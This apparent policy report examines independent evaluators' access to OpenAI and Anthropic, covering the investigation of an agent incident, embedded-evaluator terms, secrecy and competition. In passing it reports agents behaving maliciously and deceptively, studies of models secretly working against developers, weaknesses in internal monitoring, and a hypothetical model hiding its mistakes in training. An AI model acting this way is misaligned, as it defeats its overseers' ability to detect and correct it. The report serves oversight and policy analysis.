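Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its results. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site but later invited them back twice, for six days in total.

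The three reviewers couldn't have read everything themselves in six days. Spending only ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages would have taken 194 hours, and they had 144 between them if each worked eight hours a day. They had AI agents do much of the reading, and acknowledged that the agents were less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing important details.

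Relying on AI agents to review the material could have led to errors in either direction. An agent might have overlooked a message that showed a worse motive, or read a conspiracy into a few ambiguous ones. The investigators could check the passages their agents flagged, but were less likely to find what the agents had missed. Using AI to investigate AI is probably unavoidable with so much material, but it means that more computing power can't fully replace more time.

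The investigation still added important information to OpenAI's account. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July, while Wijk and colleagues included events from 26 June onwards. They also focused on what the agents were trying to do, which readers can't learn from a list of broken safeguards. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. OpenAI said the outside assessment had informed its own analysis.

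According to Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI also revealed a number of details itself, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference about a week after the investigators started. She called the incident a major warning shot.

METR later said a thorough investigation would require running every model involved to try to reproduce its behaviour, reading complete records and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder. Investigators would also search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. This would help explain why the agents behaved this way, which can't be determined by reading messages.

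Around the same time, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They worked from 21 July to 11 August and found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the fixes.

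### The promise to let evaluators work inside

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic explained how the arrangement should work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*:

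1. The evaluators get about as much access as an employee.
2. They watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about building and using them, and talk directly to staff.
3. They use what they learn to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to look for problems it has missed.
4. They report incidents and give the public a better-informed account of the risks and benefits.

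The second step is the biggest change from earlier reviews. A team that tests a finished model may discover that the model hides information, but the team can't easily tell whether staff noticed this two months earlier and decided to carry on. An evaluator who was at the company at the time could ask them.

### Accenture and its other business

The first evaluator Anthropic announced, on 18 September, was the consulting company Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, including by trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said that governments or a shared fund should provide the money in the long run.

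Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic presented this as an advantage because Accenture knows how customers use AI in practice, but it is also a conflict of interest. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, found that a popular kind of model was too unreliable for companies to use, it would be giving Accenture's customers bad news about something Accenture helps them install. Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but wouldn't remove this conflict.

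On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Nobody has shown that Accenture's payment depends on its findings. Whether it meets the first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic and its rivals.

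### Six METR staff join Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

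Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons.
- Evaluators in the second tier see more and have more freedom to publish.
- Evaluators in the third tier have access close to an employee's. As of October, METR was the only one.

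The access tiers make sense, because a biologist who checks one chapter doesn't need to see everything in the company. But Anthropic decides who belongs in which tier, so an evaluator who wants to move up a tier has a reason to avoid annoying it. An outside body could assign the tiers instead.

Some security specialists doubted that six people would be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while important things went unreviewed. This seems right if their job is to check everything, since the largest banks reportedly have hundreds of resident examiners. But six people could still investigate a few well-chosen questions well, as METR's first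 large study at Anthropic showed.

### METR measures how fast Anthropic is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to prepare for each new danger. METR began this work before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the new embedded programme.

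METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined work equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on training, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models.

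METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and the overall estimate of two are both right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

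Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because a faster programmer doesn't make the whole company equally fast. An outside reviewer was useful here because it had no reason to take the company's enthusiasm or reassurances at face value.

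The main weakness is that readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also measures tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve at than the judgement needed to run a research project. METR saw no major obstacle that would halt progress within a year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

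In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. It also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much the pace had increased, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

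Anthropic may have partly welcomed the estimate of faster progress, since it was preparing to go public and could benefit if investors thought it was improving quickly. METR's criticism of the August report is therefore better evidence of METR's independence than the estimate is. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it stood against its safety framework.

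### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

While OpenAI was negotiating with its own evaluators, it dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They left around early October. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company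 secrets and denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't publish the evidence, because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

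Both sides might be describing some of the same conversations. For example, an employee might tell an evaluator about a training method because it explains why a model misbehaved. The employee may think the investigation needs this information, while the company may think the employee has given away a secret. Without the records, nobody outside can tell whether something like this happened or OpenAI had a better reason. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help in either case, because employees could know in advance when they were risking their jobs.

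Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so it did not withdraw entirely. But the dismissals could still discourage other staff from speaking openly. An employee who believes a colleague lost his job for talking to METR may give an evaluator short, careful answers even when OpenAI allows her to say more.

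### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November gave each of its four outside assessors a different job:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will examine whether training encouraged this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has already happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
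- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including cases that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It will judge how good the tests are and what they leave out.
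- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI find and correct faults. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them.

Apollo's assignment is the most ambitious. If all six people work full time, they will do nearly four times as much work as METR did in its study of Anthropic. They will also examine training records and internal use, where they might find behaviour that a model hides during tests. Transluce's assignment is also useful, because a company that relies on a poor test may wrongly conclude that every model is safe.

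None of the four reviewers had enough time to finish between the announcement and early December. Even if Transluce and Apollo began at once, Transluce's six-week review would end in late December and Apollo's four-month review in March 2027.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Critics complained almost immediately that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

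An engineer who thinks her manager has ignored a failed safety test can approach an evaluator, but OpenAI will find out before she can explain the problem. After October's dismissals, she might reasonably decide to say nothing, which could defeat much of the purpose of having evaluators work inside the company.

Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessments but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

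In its defence, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro, OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord.

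Starting with small projects is sensible, because it lets a company work out how to protect its secrets before showing evaluators more of them. But OpenAI's safety staff can presumably message colleagues without asking permission, so the published terms don't give evaluators employee-like access. Whether OpenAI has broken its pledge or hasn't fulfilled it yet depends on how much access the later phases allow. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that broader access is practical.

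| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Duration | Access to staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Direct contact planned | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Four months | People OpenAI has approved, with requests to meet others | Unclear |
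| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment | Six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR gets its money from donations and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives, so it avoids the main conflict of interest that Gujarat's factory auditors had. Companies give it free tokens to use their models, which it used mainly to analyse data in its Anthropic study. It also depends on the companies for access.

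Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR criticized Anthropic's February and August reports, which suggests that it wasn't just saying what the company wanted. Its ties could still affect which problems it looks for or how strongly it objects.

METR has also advised AI developers on the safety frameworks that it may later help to check. It might be slow to notice faults in frameworks it helped to design, even if it is strict about whether developers follow them, so someone else should review the frameworks themselves.

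It would also be risky for several companies to rely on METR for most of their outside review. If METR chose a poor method, it could make the same mistake at each of them. If METR still has the 21 to 50 staff it had at the end of 2025, the six people at Anthropic are 12% to 29% of the total, so it can't expand to many more companies without hiring.

Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned this down. The refusal suggests that its owners value their independence. But a potential buyer can influence an evaluator without paying for its reports, so evaluators should disclose any takeover talks.

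### Has a review examined a decision, or changed one?

None of these reviews examined a contract about AGI. They also left out Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, so even a perfect assessment of OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't have covered what Microsoft did with those models.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came closest to examining a decision. METR looked at whether Anthropic had good enough evidence to call a risk low, and whether its models might have crossed a threshold the company had set. But METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have trained or released those models. It published its review of the February report after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

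These reviews have led to some improvements. After its May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text of its risk report. OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. The Hugging Face investigation drew attention to an incident that worried many people in the industry, and little more than two weeks later both Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in. The investigation may have contributed to those promises, but the attack itself and the public reaction would have put pressure on the companies anyway.

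No company has publicly said that it delayed or cancelled a release because of one of these reviews. A company might change its plans after reading a confidential report, and the evaluators couldn't disclose that their report had influenced it. But in the known case of OpenAI holding back a release on safety grounds, GPT-6.1 Astra, the company did so after its own researchers raised concerns.

OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. Transluce would then get information about how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. If a model did badly on a test and OpenAI released it anyway, Transluce might for the first time be able to find out why.

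## Can reviewers do their work when much must stay secret?

To find out why a company released a model, reviewers may need to read its training records, security plans and internal messages. Companies have good reasons to keep much of this from the public, and sometimes from reviewers too. They tend to call all of it confidential, but it includes at least four kinds of secret, and disclosing each kind hurts different people.

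### Who gets hurt when a secret comes out

Trade secrets, such as a better training method, are valuable because competitors don't have them, so disclosure hurts the company and its shareholders. A competitor could learn the secret from a published report or from a reviewer. A method that took a year and millions of dollars to discover may fit into one sentence, so a reviewer who moves to a rival could pass it on from memory.

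Security details, such as where a company stores its model weights and which actions its monitors miss, could help a thief steal a model, which might put everyone at risk. Even if reviewers never publish these details, their notes give thieves a second place to look. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Many security details become harmless once the company fixes the weakness, so reviewers can often publish them later.

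Some findings would help people cause harm, such as the exact wording that gets a model to assist with a biological weapon. Publishing them would hurt the public more than the company, but a vetted specialist can usually read them safely. These findings may have to stay secret permanently, because nobody can fix a weapon recipe the way a company fixes a software flaw.

A reviewer can do harm just by reading customer data or legally privileged information (mainly confidential communication between a client and a lawyer). Someone who told a chatbot about an illness may not want any stranger to read the conversation. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep that advice out of court. OpenAI has reason to worry about this while California is suing it.

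These dangers are a strong argument against giving outsiders access. Reviewers often learn most from the material that would do the most damage if it leaked, and a leak can't be undone. If a thief used a reviewer's notes to steal a dangerous model, the review could do more harm than it was likely to prevent.

Reviewers raise the risk of a leak by a smaller proportion when many people already know the secret. Suppose 300 employees can read a security plan and the company also shows it to six reviewers. If everyone is equally likely to leak it, the risk rises by about 2%. If each reviewer is ten times as likely to leak it as an employee, perhaps because the reviewer's organisation has weaker computer security, the risk rises by about 20%. But if only five employees know a secret, adding six reviewers who are just as careful more than doubles the risk. A company therefore has a much better reason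 to withhold its few most closely held secrets from reviewers than documents that hundreds of its staff can open.

### Limiting what reviewers can take away

As a precaution, a company can have reviewers read sensitive material at its office. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, their two researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times. These restrictions make it harder to copy documents, but an engineer may be less frank if an escort is listening.

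For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the review team, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly. But a summary can leave out the most important fact. According to a footnote quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an AI system that the Hugging Face investigators used to read transcripts didn't make clear that another agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

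Confidentiality agreements let a company sue a reviewer who leaks a secret. They cost little, but they can keep legitimate findings from the public. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can block publication of most of the evidence without a formal veto.

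Companies can also make reviewers wait before they work for a rival. A one-year wait might protect a training method until it is out of date, but the reviewer would lose a year of work in a field with only a few hundred specialists. AI companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, but if it applied only to individuals, METR could send different people to each.

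METR already separates its teams. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which covers unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR has new staff practise answering awkward questions and warns them that a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a prediction market can give away a secret.

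Separation can prevent a researcher who notices a warning sign at one company from asking a colleague whether it has also appeared at another. METR also tells its staff not to make sweeping statements about what AI companies can do, except in official communication, because listeners might infer something secret. This protects the companies, but it keeps some of the best-informed people from speaking freely about the industry.

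### Limiting what the public reads

Reviewers can also see secret material and leave it out of their public report. If the company and the reviewers agree in advance on narrow categories of material to remove, the company can't easily invent a reason to cut an embarrassing passage. But the company can interpret those categories too broadly, so somebody needs to check how it uses them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can work. METR read the full report and asked four questions about Anthropic's cuts:

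- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Were its stated reasons right?
- Did the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
- Did they affect any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had made five cuts to the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of those four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. METR reviewed only passages that had been in the report, and didn't assess whether Anthropic should also have included things it had told METR privately.

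A reviewer can at least tell readers that something is missing. Wijk and colleagues began their report on the Hugging Face attack by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Sato listed what the public version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Such statements do very little harm, though a detailed one could give a competitor a hint.

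The review of OpenAI's monitoring had no such protection. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the cuts. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Reviewers could also give a full, confidential report to a government body, which could act on evidence that the public never sees, much as bank regulators do. But the body would need specialists who understood the report, and its copy would give thieves another target. Officials might also keep a finding quiet. For example, an intelligence agency might want to use a new hacking method instead of warning people about it.

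### The fight over publication in October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Another possible precaution was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

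By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim that it sought significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

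The account of the talks comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either company demanded. But Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports. OpenAI's denial is also compatible with it having a lot of control, because a company that can remove anything it considers confidential can shape a report without approval rights.

On 14 October, METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about cuts and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its terms with METR, and OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced for its work at OpenAI, which differ from METR's in important ways:

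| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can the company ask the reviewer to remove? | Material in narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What can the reviewer say about the cuts? | What kind of material they covered and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
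| Can the reviewer publish what staff say? | News reports mention no special rule | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

News reports disagree about whether METR can see the material in Anthropic's three categories. One CNA story called it off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described it as material that METR might have to leave out of its reports, and mentioned only "certain" details of architecture. The difference matters because a model's architecture, its basic design, can affect safety. For example, a new design might let a model reason more in a form that people can't read. A reviewer could warn the public about this without describing the design, but might never find out about it without access.

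Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, and Mowshowitz reports that Transluce can't share results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public. The full contracts could contain further limits, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely see the terms on which AI companies give outsiders access.

### What would the public learn from a damaging finding?

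Suppose a reviewer discovers that an unreleased model learned to hide its mistakes during training. An engineer says her manager learned of this in June and decided to carry on. The reviewer traces the problem to an unusual way of rewarding the model, which the company regards as a valuable trade secret.

Under Anthropic's terms with METR, the company couldn't block the finding. Judging by the terms that are public, METR could also report what the engineer said without asking the company to confirm it. The reward method isn't obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture, so METR might be able to describe it. If Anthropic insisted on removing it, METR could say that it had cut a detail about training and thought the cut was unjustified. Readers would still learn that the model hides mistakes and that the manager reportedly knew, but not how the reward worked.

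Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the reward method, even though it was part of the evidence. Apollo could explain that this made its conclusion harder to check. It would also have to ask OpenAI to confirm that the manager knew in June, or find independent proof. Apollo's access includes records of monitoring and of changes to training, so it might find a dated alert that the manager had answered. If it found nothing and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo couldn't publish the account, but it could say that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that the model hides mistakes, but probably not that anyone had knowingly let the problem continue.

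Under the terms of the summer's monitoring review, readers might have seen only a general sentence about weaknesses in training. OpenAI could have removed even that sentence if it counted as sensitive, and the reviewers couldn't have told anyone about the cut.

The confirmation rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misunderstood her manager or repeated a rumour, and a company should be able to correct a false claim before it is published. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI has a process for giving statements about what assessors learn informally. But OpenAI can confirm the comments that make it look good and refuse to confirm the others. Suppose staff make five favourable comments and five unfavourable ones, all true and none independently provable. If OpenAI confirms all the favourable comments and only two of the unfavourable ones, it will look much better than it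 should.

Apollo's right to disclose refusals makes this less misleading, especially if Apollo can say how many there were. A fairer rule would let the reviewer publish a staff member's claim, labelled as unconfirmed, with the company's reply beside it. The reviewer would need to hide the staff member's identity, which may be difficult if only three people attended the meeting.

### Which parts of an AGI agreement need secrecy?

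A contract is easier to show to reviewers than a model. A lawyer who reads the whole text learns little that would help a rival build a better system, and the contract is unlikely to contain instructions for causing harm. So the parties have little reason to withhold any of it from a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement, except perhaps security details that only a few specialists need to see.

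For the public, the answer depends on the term:

| Term of the agreement | Who could publication hurt? | What the companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and revenue shares | The companies, when they negotiate with others | Whether any payment depends on AGI |
| Technical schedules, such as how one company sends model weights to the other | Everyone, if they help a thief | That the schedules exist and whether a reviewer has checked them |
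| Limits on computing power | The companies, if an exact figure reveals their plans | A range |
| The definition of AGI | Hardly anyone | The full wording |
| Who decides whether a system is AGI, and how | Hardly anyone | The full procedure |
| Safety duties before and after AGI | Hardly anyone, if security details stay out | The duties and who can enforce them |

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft published the size of OpenAI's cloud purchase and of Microsoft's stake, but kept the definition of AGI secret. It's hard to see how the definition could have been more useful to competitors than those figures.

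If billions of dollars depend on whether a model meets the definition, investors have a good reason to want a public argument about each new model, though the companies might object that publishing the definition would start such arguments and could move share prices. The companies would have a better reason for secrecy if the definition relied on a test, because a developer could train a model on published questions. They could then publish what the test measures and the score a model needs, and keep only the questions secret.

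A definition of AGI might also contain a sensitive financial figure, such as the reported $100 billion profit threshold. Publishing the figure could reveal something about what the companies owed investors, but without it nobody could judge whether the definition made sense. The companies would do better to choose a definition that didn't depend on confidential finances.

### Trusting a reviewer you can't check

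Even with good terms, people who can't see the evidence have to trust the reviewer. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report, METR at first had a significant objection about whether training encouraged the model to seek power. METR downgraded this to a minor objection after Anthropic privately shared more results. It also dropped an objection about why the model refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, because Anthropic had privately explained the cause. Readers can't check whether either change was right.

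Reviewers may also hold back without being told to. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that companies would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. One LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* concluded that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut passages and refuse to invite the investigators back.

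The commenter is right that this weakens the report. But without a reviewer, readers would have to trust OpenAI, which knows more and has much more to gain from a reassuring answer. Even an imperfect reviewer can catch some errors that the company would have missed or hidden. For example, METR told readers something it had learned only from private correspondence, that one of Anthropic's checks had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments.

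Reviewers can also reduce how much readers have to take on trust. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they can check. A second reviewer, whom the company hasn't chosen, could read the full evidence and say publicly whether the first had described it fairly. A few more people would then see the secrets, but that seems a reasonable risk when the conclusion is that a dangerous system is safe to release.

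Companies could also agree to publish withheld evidence once it is no longer sensitive, perhaps 90 days after they fix a security flaw or two years after they first use a training method. A reviewer who had misled the public would then risk being found out. Some evidence, such as weapon instructions or patients' conversations, would still be unsafe to publish after two years, so the public would depend on a second reviewer or a government body to check the first reviewer's work.

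## Would scrutiny cost a company or a country its lead?

A common objection to outside review is that it would let a less careful developer take the lead in AI. This assumes that review is expensive, that it causes delay, and that the delay lets the other developer get ahead. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because a cheap review can still be slow, and a delay may not change who leads.

### The fees are small

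Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding audits would cost only several million dollars a year. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, takes in more than $100 billion a year, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). At that rate, about 26 minutes of Azure's revenue would cover a year of audits costing $5 million.

Larger programmes cost more. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. A company also has to give reviewers computing power and the time of engineers who are already busy. But $200 million would be only 1% of revenue for a developer that sold $20 billion of AI a year.

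Delaying a model's release for an audit could cost a company far more than the audit's fees. If the model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a one-month delay could cost 100 times as much as a $5 million audit. The objection to outside review therefore depends mostly on how long reviews delay releases.

### How much of a lead does a delay use up?

Suppose a review delays a company's release by four weeks. If the nearest rival is 17 weeks behind, the company's lead shrinks to 13 weeks. If the rival is two weeks behind, it releases two weeks before the company does. If both companies have to go through the same review, the gap between them doesn't change.

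The effect on a company's lead also depends on whether the delays add up. A company waiting to release one model can usually carry on training the next, so its lead would stay at about 13 weeks however many models it released. If it had to stop training during every review, each review would take another four weeks off its lead, leaving it one week ahead after four models and three weeks behind after five. A review before release is much easier to defend on competitive grounds than one that repeatedly stops training.

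A four-week review can delay a release by less than four weeks. If the company needs three weeks for its own final tests and the reviewers work at the same time, the release slips by one week.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" and said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

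Other delays also seem to have set companies back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Before going public, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", but its post gives no figure.

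The companies have some reason to exaggerate these sacrifices. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't confirm the six-week delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

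Anthropic and OpenAI also chose these three delays themselves, and no company has said that an outside review made it postpone a release. So although there is fairly good evidence that waiting puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, there is very little evidence that review has caused much waiting.

### Why a race can make everyone less careful

A company losing its lead makes the world less safe only if the company that overtakes it is less careful. Each company may believe its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. The more worrying possibility is that competition makes every company less careful than it would like to be.

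*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses how careful to be, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

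A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams then does best by choosing:

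*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

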